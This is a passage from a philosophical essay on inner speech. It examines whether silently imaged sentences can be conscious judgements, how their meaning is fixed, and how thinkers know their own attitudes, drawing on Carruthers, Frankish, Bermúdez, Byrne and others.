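Peters also challenges the idea that sentences take effect only after interpretation. When someone interprets her inner speech, she forms another judgement, such as that she believes it will rain. If every judgement had to work through an image that needed interpreting, this one would need an image too, and so on without end. Carruthers avoids the regress by allowing some judgements to interact directly and restricting his claim to those that are widely available. Peters therefore looks for evidence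 about reasoning that uses widely available judgements.

Peters relies partly on a 1996 experiment in which Scott and colleagues gave autistic children problems that required combining several premises, such as inferring that X is bigger than Z because X is bigger than Y and Y is bigger than Z. Most of the children failed a separate test of understanding that someone else had a false belief. Yet they reasoned about as well as the comparison groups and gave equally good reasons for their answers. Peters argues that these children should have done worse if people had to interpret their imagery as expressing a belief before they could reason from it.

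The result counts somewhat against Carruthers, but the test was about another person's false belief. A child could fail it and still tell whether she herself was asserting something or only supposing it.

Peters also cites DeWall and colleagues, who found that people who solved logic puzzles while counting how often the word "time" occurred in a song did worse than people who only solved the puzzles. Others first thought of a former partner and then tried to stop, which was meant to keep unconscious processes busy, and they did no worse. Peters concludes that some of the attitudes involved in logical reasoning are conscious. But Carruthers also expects logical reasoning to depend on conscious imagery, and listening for a word in a song could easily disrupt inner speech. The experiment shows that the reasoning depends on something conscious, but not whether that is a judgement or an image.

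Another of Peters's points is more useful to the vehicle view. If images sometimes lead straight to inferences and decisions, with no interpretation in between, then they do what judgements do, and there is little reason to deny that they are judgements. The vehicle view must still explain how a sentence could come to have that role.

### The sentence as a commitment

Frankish's explanation is that the thinker adopts a policy of using the sentence as a premise. He illustrates this kind of thinking with a man who is invited to a party, an example Kompa (2023) retells in *Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought*.

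1. The man silently asks himself whether he wants to go. His language system interprets the question much as if someone else had asked it, and passes the interpretation to other parts of his mind.
2. Partly automatic processes predict that Henry will be there, and the man puts this into silent words.
3. Those words raise another question, whether he wants to meet Henry.
4. More reasoning, again partly automatic, suggests that Henry will probably want to talk about the budget cuts.
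5. The man decides that he would rather avoid Henry, so he will not go.

Automatic processes supply most of the answers, but the silent questions determine what those processes work on. Commitment explains how the man gets from one step to the next. If he were only entertaining the idea that Henry will be there, he might ask whether it was true. Once he accepts it as a premise, he can ask whether he wants to see Henry. His final decision may be the same kind of commitment, but about what to do.

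Carruthers can object that a commitment has no effect unless the man remembers it and wants to keep it. This memory and desire look like the unconscious beliefs and desires that, on his view, actually cause the man's actions. In *How we know our conscious minds*, Frankish (2009) replies to Carruthers with a two-level view of the mind, on which people interpret their unconscious thoughts but have introspective access to their conscious ones. On such a view, a conscious commitment can take effect through unconscious beliefs and desires, so their role need not prevent the commitment from being a judgement. Similarly, a court's verdict settles a case even though it puts someone in prison only because officials know about it and are willing to enforce it.

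The comparison helps Frankish only if the unconscious processes carry out the commitment without reopening the question. Suppose the man says "I won't go", but his mind then weighs the boredom of Henry's conversation against the rudeness of staying away, and this second weighing determines what he does. Carruthers would be right about that occasion, and the sentence would have been only one more consideration in that weighing.

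The nervous passenger poses no problem for Frankish, since she doesn't reason from the premise that the plane is safe and may even be counting the rows to the nearest exit as she says it. A harder case is a defence lawyer who reasons for months from the premise that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Frankish could exclude the lawyer by saying that a judgement is a commitment to use a premise generally, not just for one task, made because the thinker takes it to be true. That seems right, but taking something to be true sounds very much like judging it, which is what the commitment was supposed to explain.

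On this account, the man with the slow watch may have made a real commitment and failed to keep it, as people do with resolutions. But if he never drew any inference from the sentence, even at the station, it is hard to see what his commitment amounted to beyond saying the words.

### The feeling that an answer is right

Munroe holds that an imaged sentence functions as a judgement when a *feeling of rightness* leads the system that monitors thinking to treat the matter as settled. The thinker does not have to adopt a policy. People have feelings about how their thinking is going, such as doubt or confidence, and these affect whether they carry on. The sentence about the shop comes to the woman's mind and feels right, so she stops considering the question and can reason from the answer. If it had felt doubtful, she might have looked up the opening hours.

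This would explain how a sentence can end inquiry before the thinker has classified it as a judgement. The feeling only has to occur and have its usual effect, so the regress that Peters describes does not start. Carruthers could say that the monitoring system's response is the real judgement and that the sentence is only what it responds to. But his tagged Mentalese sentences count as beliefs because of how other systems treat them. If that dependence doesn't disqualify a Mentalese sentence, it should not disqualify an English one.

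The monitoring system may be responding to the sentence or to an unconscious answer that came with it. The woman might have felt just as sure if the same answer had come to her without words. Her feeling would then be evidence that she had made a judgement, but not that the sentence was the judgement. Munroe's account requires the feeling to make *the sentence* available for further reasoning, and the feeling alone doesn't show that it does.

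The account handles the passenger well as long as her sentence feels wrong and she keeps worrying. But if she has just read the accident statistics, the sentence may feel right and end her doubts about the facts while she still grips the armrest. Munroe can then say that the passenger has made the judgement and is still afraid, which seems a reasonable description of many nervous flyers.

The account gives a clearer answer than Frankish's about the man at the station. If the sentence felt right and he stopped wondering about the time, he judged that his watch was slow, even if he had forgotten this by the next morning. The drawback is that the account makes ending inquiry more important than guiding action. If the sentence felt right but he would not have relied on it when asked for the time even a minute later, it is doubtful that he had settled anything.

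### Thinking as inner speaking

Kompa defends a broader claim, that some thinking just is inner speaking. Kompa defines inner speaking unusually, counting any episode that engages the speech production system at least as far as selecting words with their grammatical roles, the second of Levelt's steps. Such an episode need not have any sound or be conscious, so imaged sentences are only some of what counts.

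Kompa's first argument, that some inner speaking is thinking, builds on Vygotsky's account of how speech becomes silent. Kompa thinks silent deliberation reuses the habits of arguing, asking and answering that people learned with others. Putting something into words makes it definite enough for the thinker to affirm, deny or reason from, as the man does with his sentences about Henry. On this view, he need not already have had a thought with the same content. Kompa concedes that nobody yet has a full account of how inner speech would begin without such a thought, but suggests it might start from images, feelings, an earlier remark to oneself or a habit of responding to things in words.

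A second argument starts from thinking and concludes that any thought with a grammar and word meanings is inner speaking. A thought that engages the speech system as far as word selection is inner speaking by definition, and one that doesn't lacks the grammar and word meanings that the speech system supplies. Defenders of Mentalese will reply that thoughts can have a grammar and meanings without the speech system. Kompa recognises this reply but regards Mentalese as a last resort, because if people learn to reason with one another in English or German, it would seem wasteful to switch to a different language when they reason alone.

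The definition also makes it too easy to identify the thought with inner speech. On the expression view, the woman's judgement would trigger the selection of the words "shop" and "shut", so her thought would in a sense engage the speech system, but it would still be the cause of her inner speech. To establish the identity, Kompa needs to show that the episode of speaking has the effects of the thought, which Kompa and Carruthers agree is what matters.

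The claim also covers more than judgement. The passenger is speaking silently, and she may be thinking too, since she is trying to calm herself down. The definition doesn't determine whether she believes what she says. Likewise, the sentence about the slow watch could count as thinking if it played a decisive part in the man's reasoning at the station, whatever he did later. To say whether either sentence is a judgement, Kompa would have to add something like Frankish's commitment or Munroe's feeling of rightness.

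### Whether inner speech has to be an action

If a judgement is a commitment, it may seem that inner speech must be something people do rather than something that happens to them. Gregory argues against treating inner speech as action, while Frankfort argues for it.

The woman glanced at her watch and the words came. She doesn't seem to have intended to say them. If she had intended to say exactly those words, the intention would already have contained her conclusion. The sentence would then be an action, but one that expressed a thought she had already formed, much as the expression view holds.

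A defender of the view that inner speech is action can reply that people often aim at a result without knowing what it will be. Someone can search for lost keys, and can likewise talk a question through to reach a conclusion they don't yet have. They intend to settle the question, and the sentences are their means of doing so. This describes the man with the invitation well, but it is less convincing for the woman, who may not have been trying to settle anything when she looked at her watch. Probably only some inner speech is action.

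Frankish can allow for this, because the act his account requires is accepting the sentence, which can happen after the words arrive unbidden. But acceptance cannot be entirely up to the thinker, or the passenger would simply accept that the plane was safe. Kompa contrasts inner speech acts with mere auditory imagery, but also allows inner speech to be spontaneous or haphazard, so the account depends more on the speech system being at work than on a prior intention. Munroe's account does not require an action, since a sentence can feel right even if nobody meant to say it. If the woman turned back as soon as the words came, without doing anything she would recognise as accepting them, Munroe's account fits her case better than Frankish's.

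## Whether an image of a sentence can carry a judgement's content

Frankish and Munroe both assume that the woman's silent sentence means that the shop will be shut. This assumption needs some defence if the sentence is a mental image. An image of a dog represents a dog, so an image of a spoken sentence ought to represent a spoken sentence, with its particular sounds. But her judgement is about a shop being shut, which has no particular sound for the image to represent.

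In *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, Langland-Hassan (2014) argues that inner speech always represents sounds. People use it to judge silently whether differently spelled words, such as "ate" and "eight", rhyme. Sound also matters in memory tasks whose instructions never mention it. In 1966 Alan Baddeley found that people correctly recalled sequences of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, cap, map, can", only about 10% of the time, compared with about 80% for sequences such as "pit, day, cow, pen, sup". Words with similar meanings, such as "huge, big, long, wide, tall", were only slightly harder to recall. If people hold such lists in mind by repeating them silently, the repetition must represent how the words sound.

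### Sound and meaning in one state

The difficulty is to explain how a mental state that represents the sound of words could also represent what they mean. Langland-Hassan's example is the silent sentence "Jones deserves justice". A state with both contents would be like a sentence in a strange language that always means two unrelated things at once: that some English words have a certain sound, and that Jones deserves justice. It is hard to see how anyone could reason reliably with such a sentence.

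Philosophers also identify mental states by their causes and effects, and these differ between a thought about the sound of the sentence and a thought about Jones. The first leads to conclusions about rhyme and rhythm, while the second might lead someone to write to the appeal court. No single pattern of causes and effects suits both. The same problem arises if we identify the state by its physical properties in the brain. A printed word can mean almost anything because only convention connects its shape with its meaning, but a brain state represents what it does because of its causes and effects. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the state suited to representing the sound of "justice" were also suited to representing justice.

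The *binding problem* is how an image of a sentence can both represent the sentence's sound and carry its meaning. The obvious solution is that there are two states, one that represents the sound of an English sentence and another that means that Jones deserves justice. This threatens the view that inner speech is the vehicle of conscious judgement, because only the second state could be the judgement. As Machery argued, the English sounds in the image are no evidence that the judgement is in English.

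### Ways of joining them or keeping them apart

Carruthers thinks that the mind can combine the sound of an imagined sentence with its meaning. When someone sees a dog, different parts of her brain register its colour, its shape and the fact that it is a dog, and her mind gathers this information into a single "object file". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers proposes that the mind similarly opens an "event file" for an imagined utterance. The file records the sounds, and the comprehension system works out their meaning and adds it, so the person experiences a single event with both sound and meaning.

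Langland-Hassan had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. Being brown and being a dog can go in one file because the same animal is both. But the sounds of "Jones deserves justice" belong to an utterance, and an utterance doesn't deserve justice. At most, the file can record that an utterance has these sounds and means that Jones deserves justice. Someone could accept this thought about the utterance while believing that Jones doesn't deserve justice.

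Munroe's version adds an estimate of how likely the utterance is to be true. This is an improvement, because anyone who takes an utterance to mean that Jones deserves justice, and takes it to be true, is committed to the claim that Jones deserves justice. But the thinker still has to get from a claim about an utterance to a claim about Jones. If she does so by forming a further thought about Jones, that thought plays the role of the judgement, and the imaged sentence fails Carruthers's own test for a vehicle.

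The philosopher Jesse Prinz has a different account of how one state can have both contents, which Martínez-Manrique and Vicente discuss in *The activity view of inner speech* (2015). Prinz holds that an image produced from a stored concept inherits the concept's meaning while also carrying information about sound. On his view, the two contents don't interfere, because a person attends to them at different times. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente ask what makes attending to the sound feel different from attending to the meaning. Because Prinz thinks that everything in consciousness is sensory, he has to appeal to a further image, and the same question arises about that image. This is a good objection to Prinz, but a defender of the vehicle view need not agree that everything in consciousness is sensory.

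According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez holds that inner speech has an auditory feel but represents only what the words mean, so there are not two contents to join. Speech aloud is similar in that a spoken sentence has a sound without being about that sound. Bermúdez adds that inner speech could help people judge rhymes even if it doesn't represent sounds.

Langland-Hassan considers a similar suggestion, based on the fact that a reader can tell that "filibuster" is longer than "pen" although neither word represents its own length. The reader can do this because she sees the words and her visual system represents their length. Nobody perceives an inner sentence through the ears, so he thinks the best explanation of silent rhyming is that the inner sentence represents sounds. Bermúdez's proposal would suit the vehicle view very well because it leaves one state with one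 content, but it needs an account of how people compare sounds that they feel and do not represent.

Gauker also avoids the problem by separating inner speech from its imagery. On his view, the silent English sentence has only a meaning, and the image wrongly represents it as having a sound, so no state needs both contents. The drawback is that, if Gauker is right, the woman judges with the silent English sentence, and the image she notices is not her judgement.

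Others accept that several states occur together. Langland-Hassan thinks that this is the only workable way for inner speech to have a meaning, but finds it puzzling that a thought which isn't in English should accompany an image of English sounds. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente explain the pairing by treating inner speech as the activity of speaking, which involves representations of meaning, grammar and sound, all produced by one system. On their account, this activity begins with an intention to express a certain thought, so the thought comes before the words. This counts against identifying the whole activity with the judgement, and favours the view that inner speech expresses it.

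### Jackendoff's view that only the sounds are conscious

The linguist Ray Jackendoff agrees that sound and meaning are separate, and argues that people are conscious only of the sound. In his half of Jackendoff and Lobina's *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech* (2020), he describes a sentence as having linked sound, grammatical and conceptual structures, with the sound structure made of phonemes and syllables. In his view, the conceptual structure is the thought, and all reasoning happens there, unconsciously. The conscious sound comes with a "feeling of meaningfulness" that arises when the brain detects a link between the sounds and a concept.

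Jackendoff gives two main arguments that conscious language depends on sound, and that meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. First, people can "hear" a nonsense phrase such as "otkin adarab utal" in their heads, so an experience can seem like language without having any meaning. Second, someone with a word on the tip of her tongue has its meaning, since she can reject wrong suggestions, but she is conscious only of a vague feeling and perhaps a first letter.

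The nonsense phrase shows that meaning isn't necessary for an experience of words, not that meaning adds nothing when present. A feeling of meaningfulness can distinguish "bank" from "otkin", but not one sense of "bank" from the other, because the word is meaningful and sounds the same in both senses. Jackendoff could say that the two senses come with different visual images or expectations, but people often seem to understand such a word in one way without picturing anything.

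If Jackendoff is right, there are no conscious judgements in the ordinary sense, only conscious sounds linked to unconscious judgements. The sounds are still important, in his view, because they provide a "handle" on a thought, which lets a person hold it steady, recall it later, compare it with others or treat it as a hypothesis. He thinks people could not have acquired number systems, science or philosophy without such handles. But the handle is distinct from the thought itself, and Jackendoff says that strings of phonemes are the wrong sort of thing to reason with.

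### What the words leave open

Even if an imaged sentence can have a meaning, its words may be less specific than the judgement. Suppose a man pouring tea for several guests silently says "Jane's cup is full" and moves on to the next person. His words could be about the cup that Jane owns, the cup that she made or the cup that she is drinking from. They also leave open what is in it, and whether it is full to the brim or only full enough. The man has settled most of this. He moves on because he has concluded that the cup in front of Jane has enough tea in it.

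This kind of indeterminacy is one of the main objections that Martínez-Manrique and Vicente raise in *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought* (2010). Their own example of an indeterminate possessive is "John's car is fast", and they think that all sentences are indeterminate in some way. In *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique develop the point into an argument that whatever carries a thought must be explicit, meaning that it must itself determine what the thought is. Sentences of natural language are not explicit, they argue, so they cannot carry thoughts.

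The premise about explicitness is open to doubt, because thoughts may be indefinite too. In Jackendoff's example, a waiter tells a colleague, "The ham sandwich over in the corner wants more coffee." The waiter means a customer, but there may be no fact about whether he means the one who ordered the sandwich or the one who is eating it, and he has no need to decide. Picazo Jaque (2019) argues more generally, in *Are mental representations underdeterminacy-free?*, that nobody has ruled out that mental representations are as indeterminate as sentences. If they are, Mentalese has the same defect as English, and the argument gives no reason to prefer it.

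These replies work for some of what the words leave open. The man with the teapot may never have considered whether a cup counts as full when the tea is an inch below the brim. But he has a particular cup in mind, and the words alone do not specify which one.

The difficulty is worse when inner speech comes in fragments. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente discuss someone to whom the words "Meeting tomorrow!" suddenly occur. She knows which meeting she has in mind, but the words do not identify it or show whether she is remembering it or deciding to hold it. Prinz suggests that remembering and deciding come with different feelings. Even if they do, no feeling could identify the meeting. Similarly, Munroe's feeling of rightness might explain why a sentence counts as a judgement, but not what the judgement is about.

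Martínez-Manrique and Vicente conclude that inner speech prompts thoughts without carrying them. A chairperson can tell a speaker that her time is up by saying "no time", but could just as well point at a watch. People keep their inner speech short because the listener already knows everything the speaker knows. This convincingly explains why inner speech is fragmentary, and it means that many conscious conclusions are not imaged sentences in any full sense, though some may be. The same paper mentions a study by Langdon and colleagues in which healthy people, and people with schizophrenia who heard voices, were both most likely to report thinking in full sentences.

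### Bermúdez's argument from thinking about thoughts

Bermúdez thinks that full sentences are indispensable for thinking consciously about thoughts, as people do when they check whether one belief supports another or work out what someone else believes. Bernués and Jorba (2025) set out his argument in detail in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*.

1. To think consciously about a thought, a person has to have that thought before her mind in a conscious form.
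2. The form must be like language or like a picture.
3. It must show how the thought is built up from its parts.
4. Pictures do not show this, but sentences do.
5. Sentences of Mentalese are not conscious.
6. So she has to hold the thought in mind as a sentence of a natural language.

The sentence will usually be in inner speech, though Bermúdez allows that it could be written down or spoken aloud. Much of the argument depends on the third step. Someone who thinks that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant must be able to think other things about the church and the restaurant, and to think of other objects as to the left of one another. The sentence has separate words for the church, the restaurant and the relation between them. A picture of the street shows the same buildings in the same places, but it fits the thought that the restaurant is to the right of the church equally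 well.

The argument gives less support to the vehicle view than it may seem to, because it makes the sentence something a person thinks *about*. Someone checking a proof on a blackboard may need to see the written sentences, but they are not the vehicle of her belief in the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez himself holds that the underlying thoughts occur in a subconscious language of thought.

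Bernués and Jorba doubt that people need sentences even for this purpose. They cite experiments with young children and with adults whose inner speech is blocked, and they also describe an everyday case. A man sees from the street that the light is on in his flat, although his partner should still be teaching. He pictures a newspaper front page that announced a city holiday, remembers that schools close early on such days and concludes that she is home. He need not have put any of the premises into words.

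The example shows that people can reason consciously without sentences, but the man is thinking about his partner and the holiday, not about his thoughts, so Bermúdez can accept it. Bernués and Jorba have a better objection to the second step. Someone who reports having a thought without words or images can still refer to it as "this thought" and go on to describe it. Bermúdez would have to say either that she can pick out the thought this way but cannot examine its logic, or that she has misdescribed her experience.

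### Where the meaning is settled

In 2018 Bermúdez replied to the point about indeterminacy by saying that unconscious processes settle what an inner sentence means. Bernués and Jorba argue that inner speech would then be either superfluous or quite unlike what people experience. If unconscious processes supply the full meaning, the single word "supermarket!" should serve as well as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes", and there is no reason to insist on full sentences. If extra words do help, because they reveal more of the thought's structure, then a logical formula would reveal it best, but hardly anyone's inner speech sounds like "for every *x*, if *x* has the property *y*...".

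Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, answers by asking when the unconscious processes operate. He concedes that inner speech would be redundant if they turned an ambiguous inner sentence into a second, more definite representation, which the person then thought about. But he thinks they don't do this. If the person were consciously thinking about the second representation, it would have to be conscious too. Someone who ran through an argument in her head would then be aware of it twice, once in words and once in a more precise form, and nobody seems to have that experience. Nor do people first hear meaningless sounds in their heads and understand them later.

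Bermúdez places the processing before the conscious episode. By the time the man with the teapot is aware of the words "Jane's cup is full", they are already about the cup in front of her. This also fits the fact that people seldom doubt what their own fragments of inner speech mean, even when nothing they have just said to themselves supplies the missing words. Bermúdez answers the complaint that inner speech still does not settle the meaning by saying that he never claimed it did. He holds that its role is to make a thought available for reflection, which is a different task from removing ambiguity.

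He has three answers to the suggestion that only logical formulas would reveal a thought's structure. First, his argument needs only the modest kind of structure found in the sentence about the church. Second, ordinary language can handle harder cases, since medieval logicians explained in Latin the difference between every farmer beating some donkey or other and every farmer beating the same donkey. Third, anyone who wants to put a thought into a formula has to start from a sentence. These answers convincingly refute that side of the dilemma.

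Bermúdez's distinction explains why "supermarket!" might not be enough. The word may have a definite meaning for the person who says it, but it does not display the need to go and the closing time as separate parts that she could question one by one. Bernués and Jorba anticipated this answer and had some sympathy with it, though they found no sign of it in his earlier work. The answer shows that full sentences are useful in careful reflection, but not that they are necessary. If she is already conscious of everything that "supermarket!" means to her, it is unclear why she could not question the closing time without first putting it into words.

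The new timing helps the vehicle view, because Carruthers's original defence also required interpretation to come before the event that has the thought's effects. Bermúdez shows that this is compatible with indeterminate words, but he does not show that the words contribute to those effects. Suppose that on another evening Jane has lent her favourite cup to Tom. The man silently says "Jane's cup is full", means the cup that she owns, and passes over Tom. The words are the same as before, but he acts differently because he means something different. If he had said "Jane has plenty" on the first evening, with the same cup in mind as he had then, he would still have passed over Jane. His action seems to depend on the interpretation and not on the English words. If the interpretation is a Mentalese sentence attached to the image, as in Carruthers's later paper, the English words again risk failing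 Carruthers's test for a vehicle, and the binding problem returns.

A defender of the vehicle view can avoid this only by denying that the interpretation is a separate mental item. Bermúdez mentions such an option in a footnote, with some sympathy. It comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that context and shared practices, not anything in a person's mind, settle whom or what the person is speaking of. The words "Jane's cup is full" would then be about a particular cup because of where the man is looking and what he is doing, just as they would be if he said them aloud. The sentence could be the whole vehicle of his judgement without being explicit. This seems to be the vehicle view's best option. It is plausible while the cup is in front of him, but less so the next day, when he is at work and recalls which cup he meant, because by then only something in his own mind can connect the words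 with that cup.

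## How a thinker gets from the sentence to knowledge of the judgement

A shop manager finds forty pounds missing from the day's takings. On the bus home, the sentence "Colin took the money" runs through her head. A minute later she can still recall the words, and she knows that "Colin" meant the new assistant and "the money" meant the missing forty pounds. She can correctly report the content of her thought by putting the words after "I have just thought that", a method Carruthers described in the 1990s.

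She may still not know whether she had concluded that Colin took the money. She had been going through everyone who used the till that day, and may only have been trying out the idea that it was him. Or she may have been practising what to tell the owner in the morning, or remembering what another assistant muttered at closing time. The words would have been the same in each case. If she tells the owner "I decided on the bus that it was Colin", she may be reporting a judgement she never made.

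To know her own judgement, then, the manager has to know both the content of her thought, that Colin took the money, and her attitude to it, which might be judging, supposing or rehearsing. She can learn the content by recalling the sentence and still not know her attitude. Several theories of how people know their own thoughts have the same weakness, in that they explain how she knows the content but not how she knows her attitude.

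### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers now thinks that the manager learns both the content and the attitude in much the same way as she would learn what somebody else was thinking. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* summarises his Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, which holds that people have a single faculty, which psychologists call *mindreading*, to work out what anyone thinks, including themselves. This faculty receives only sensory information, including mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds, and always has to interpret it. The manager uses the same method for her own mind and Colin's, but she knows more about her own because she has access to her own inner speech and mental images and not to his.

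Inner speech matters to this theory because behaviour is vague evidence of what someone thinks or wants. Wilkinson, who rejects the theory, gives the example of John, who walks to the fridge, in *The Agentive Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge* (2020). An onlooker can tell that John wants something he believes is in there. If John first says "I'm getting a Coke", the onlooker also knows what he wants. The manager on the bus is sitting still, so her behaviour reveals nothing about what she thinks of Colin, and her silent sentence is the best evidence she has.

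The mindreading faculty can also use whatever accompanied the sentence. If she had just pictured Colin with his hand in the till and felt a rush of anger, it would probably classify the sentence as a conclusion. If she had pictured the owner's office, it might classify it as a rehearsal. This is an advantage over recall alone, because one process can identify both the content and the attitude. But it can misclassify the sentence, for example if she was angry about something else.

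Most people don't notice themselves doing any of this. Carruthers explains why by comparing it with listening to someone else. The faculty quickly forms a first interpretation of the other person's words from their grammar, tone and context, but it also allows that people may lie or hide their motives. If the first interpretation has weak support, or a mistake would be serious, the listener slows down and considers alternatives, and so becomes aware that she is interpreting. In her own case, Carruthers suggests, the faculty relies on two shortcuts: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is, and if she thinks she isn't, she isn't. These don't allow for error, so the first interpretation stands and she never notices that there was an alternative. Carruthers thinks the same shortcuts explain why so many philosophers have believed that people cannot be wrong about their own thoughts.

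This is a good explanation of why people usually feel certain, but it fits the manager less well. If the shortcuts prevent further inquiry, it should simply seem to her either that she had concluded that Colin was guilty or that she had been rehearsing. Carruthers says only that the first interpretation "almost invariably" stands, so he can allow exceptions, but he would need to explain why her case is one.

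A commentator on Carruthers's essay raises a different problem. Suppose a man silently says that university fees should not go up, and infers that he believes this. He seems to need some reason to think that he usually believes what he silently says. It is hard to see how he could have learned this without often comparing his inner speech with beliefs he knew about in another way.

The commentator admits that Carruthers may not have this kind of inference in mind. On a common view, a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has never checked that process. A child can know that her mother is cross without testing her own ability to tell. The man could also check whether he means what he says about fees by comparing it with how he votes, as he would with someone else. These replies seem adequate, but they make self-knowledge only as reliable as the mindreading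 faculty, and much of Carruthers's evidence for the theory consists of cases in which people sincerely misreport their own attitudes.

### How interpretation could favour the right answer

The philosopher Franz Knappik agrees that people have to interpret their inner speech, but argues that they are in a much better position to do so than an eavesdropper. He wants to explain why people are especially reliable about their own conscious thoughts, why their inner speech rarely seems ambiguous to them, and why they have a sense of producing it themselves.

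Knappik treats interpretation as Bayesian inference. The interpreter begins with a probability for each possible meaning and revises it according to how well that meaning fits the words. The silent sentence of the man hurrying to the bank fits both senses of "bank" about equally well, so it leaves the starting odds unchanged. A stranger with no other information might begin with even odds and remain undecided. If the man's own interpretation began with odds of nine to one in favour of the financial sense, it would end with the same odds, and he would probably never notice the ambiguity.

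Knappik appeals to the way speakers monitor their own words to explain why the man's starting odds would be better than a stranger's. Levelt explained this monitoring with his perceptual loop. Knappik argues that people control their inner speech with the same inferences they use to interpret it, and that these inferences favour the correct interpretation because they serve to control that speech. The man also has the same vocabulary and background knowledge when he interprets the sentence as when he produces it, but Knappik thinks this is not enough to explain his better odds. Any two English speakers share most of their knowledge of the language, and many thoughts neither express a long-held attitude nor respond to the thinker's surroundings.

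The bias cannot be too strong, or speakers would never catch their own slips, as Carruthers's point about monitoring implies. In a Bayesian inference, clear enough evidence can outweigh the starting odds, so speakers with a moderate bias would still notice many of their mistakes. They would miss others, and this seems to happen. Wilkinson describes a cook who tastes a soup, thinks that it needs more pepper and says "It needs more salt". Unless she notices the slip, she will assume that she said "pepper", and this mistake about her words will give her a correct belief about what she thought.

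Knappik's proposal plausibly explains how people know what they meant. It would extend to attitudes only if the process that controls inner speech also distinguishes asserting from rehearsing. Even that might not be enough, because the nervous airline passenger could be aware of asserting that her plane is safe and still not believe it.

### Byrne's rule about the inner voice

Byrne (2011), in *Knowing that I am Thinking*, also starts from Ryle's idea that people overhear their own silent monologues, but he thinks they use a method that works only for their own minds. He states this method as a rule: "If the inner voice speaks about x, believe that you are thinking about x."

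The rule is one of the methods philosophers call *transparent*, because a person who uses them learns about her mind by attending to something else. The idea comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To find out whether she believes there is a tree in front of her, she only has to look and see whether there is one. Likewise, the manager attends to what the voice is talking about, which is Colin, and concludes that she is thinking about him. Byrne, however, does not believe that anyone has an inner voice. In his view, there are no sounds in the manager's head, only representations of sounds, which make it seem to her that a voice is speaking. So strictly speaking she cannot follow the rule, but Byrne thinks she can gain knowledge by trying to.

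Bar-On and Ochs (2018), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, set out Byrne's reasons for thinking the rule reliable. He compares it with a rule about another person: if Kylie speaks about something, believe that Kylie is thinking about it. Someone following that rule can mishear Kylie or mistake another speaker for her. Byrne thinks these mistakes do not threaten a person's beliefs about her own thoughts. If she mistook a real voice talking about water for her inner voice, she would still have to think about water to understand it, so her belief that she was thinking about water would be true.

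Bar-On and Ochs find this last point awkward for Byrne because it would leave inner speech with no special part in self-knowledge. If understanding a voice is enough to make the belief true, any voice will do, and a person could just as safely follow the rule "If Kylie speaks about x, believe that you are thinking about x". People sometimes do something similar. Someone who has been listening to John rave about a film may say, when asked, that she is thinking about the film John saw, even if she has said nothing to herself.

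If Byrne's rule is an ordinary inference from inner speech to thought, it can lead to mistakes. The philosopher Johannes Roessler gives the example of someone who silently recites a war poem. The inner speech is about war, but the person may not be thinking about war. Byrne never said that the rule was guaranteed to give true beliefs, though. He also counts musing and daydreaming as thinking, so anyone who recites the poem with some attention to its meaning may be thinking about war after all. The rule seems reliable enough as a way of learning the topic of one's thoughts.

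But the manager can learn only the topic of her thought from the rule, not its content. "Colin took the money", "Did Colin take the money?" and "Colin would never take the money" are all about Colin and the money, so applying the rule to any of them would lead her to the same belief. She would learn more by remembering the sentence. She also can't learn her attitude from the rule. Byrne himself distinguishes thinking *about* something from thinking *that* something is so, and holds that a person can think that something is so only if she believes it.

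He has a separate account of how people know what they believe. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, he defends Evans's method for beliefs and argues that it extends to other mental states, including intentions. The manager could ask herself whether Colin took the money and, if she answers yes, conclude that she believes he did. This, together with her memory of the sentence, looks like most of what she needs.

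It would still not show that she made a judgement on the bus. She might have made up her mind only when she asked herself the question. Or she might have been convinced of Colin's guilt since closing time and just been rehearsing on the bus. Evans's method is a good way to find out what she believes now, but she wants to know what she was doing a minute ago.

### Knowing what one is saying by saying it

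Carruthers, Knappik and Byrne all treat the manager as a listener who has to make sense of a sentence. But she also produced it, and people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. A man turning a door handle can say "I'm opening the door" because that is what he intends to do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*, and Roessler thinks people know what they are thinking in a similar way.

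As Bar-On and Ochs explain, Roessler distinguishes a mere act of inner speech, such as reciting the poem, from an inner speech act, such as asserting, conjecturing or wondering. The difference lies in the speaker's intention. If Roessler is right, the manager can know directly whether she was practising for the owner or asserting that Colin took the money, without inferring her attitude from the words or looking for other clues. She knew at the time because she knew what she was doing, and she may well remember it, just as people can usually say what they were doing a minute ago.

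The difficulty is that people do not conclude things on purpose. The manager can decide to consider whether Colin is guilty, but she cannot decide to conclude that he is. Roessler accepts this, but says that reaching a conclusion in words involves an intentional act, the silent assertion. He adds that the thinker can also describe this act as a conclusion because she understands how it came about, for instance that it ended a process of weighing the evidence.

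Bar-On and Ochs object that this makes self-knowledge partly inferential. Without inference, the manager knows only that she is saying that Colin took the money. To know that she has concluded it, she needs memory and background knowledge. They also suspect the explanation is circular. If she knows what she is doing because she knows her intention, a theory of self-knowledge has to explain how she knows her intention, which is itself a mental state. Roessler acknowledges that he has not fully defended the idea of practical knowledge.

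The charge of circularity is serious, but the point about inference may count in Roessler's favour. It would explain why the manager could be sure she was not rehearsing but unsure whether she had reached a conclusion. She knows what she was doing, but not whether she had considered enough of the other people who used the till for her sentence to count as a conclusion.

Wilkinson develops a similar view to argue against Carruthers. He thinks speech acts express mental states, so an assertion expresses a belief and a question expresses a desire to know. He also insists that asserting something in inner speech is really asserting it, and that this differs from imagining asserting it. Jane normally doesn't assert something by imagining that she does, just as she doesn't raise her hand by imagining that she does.

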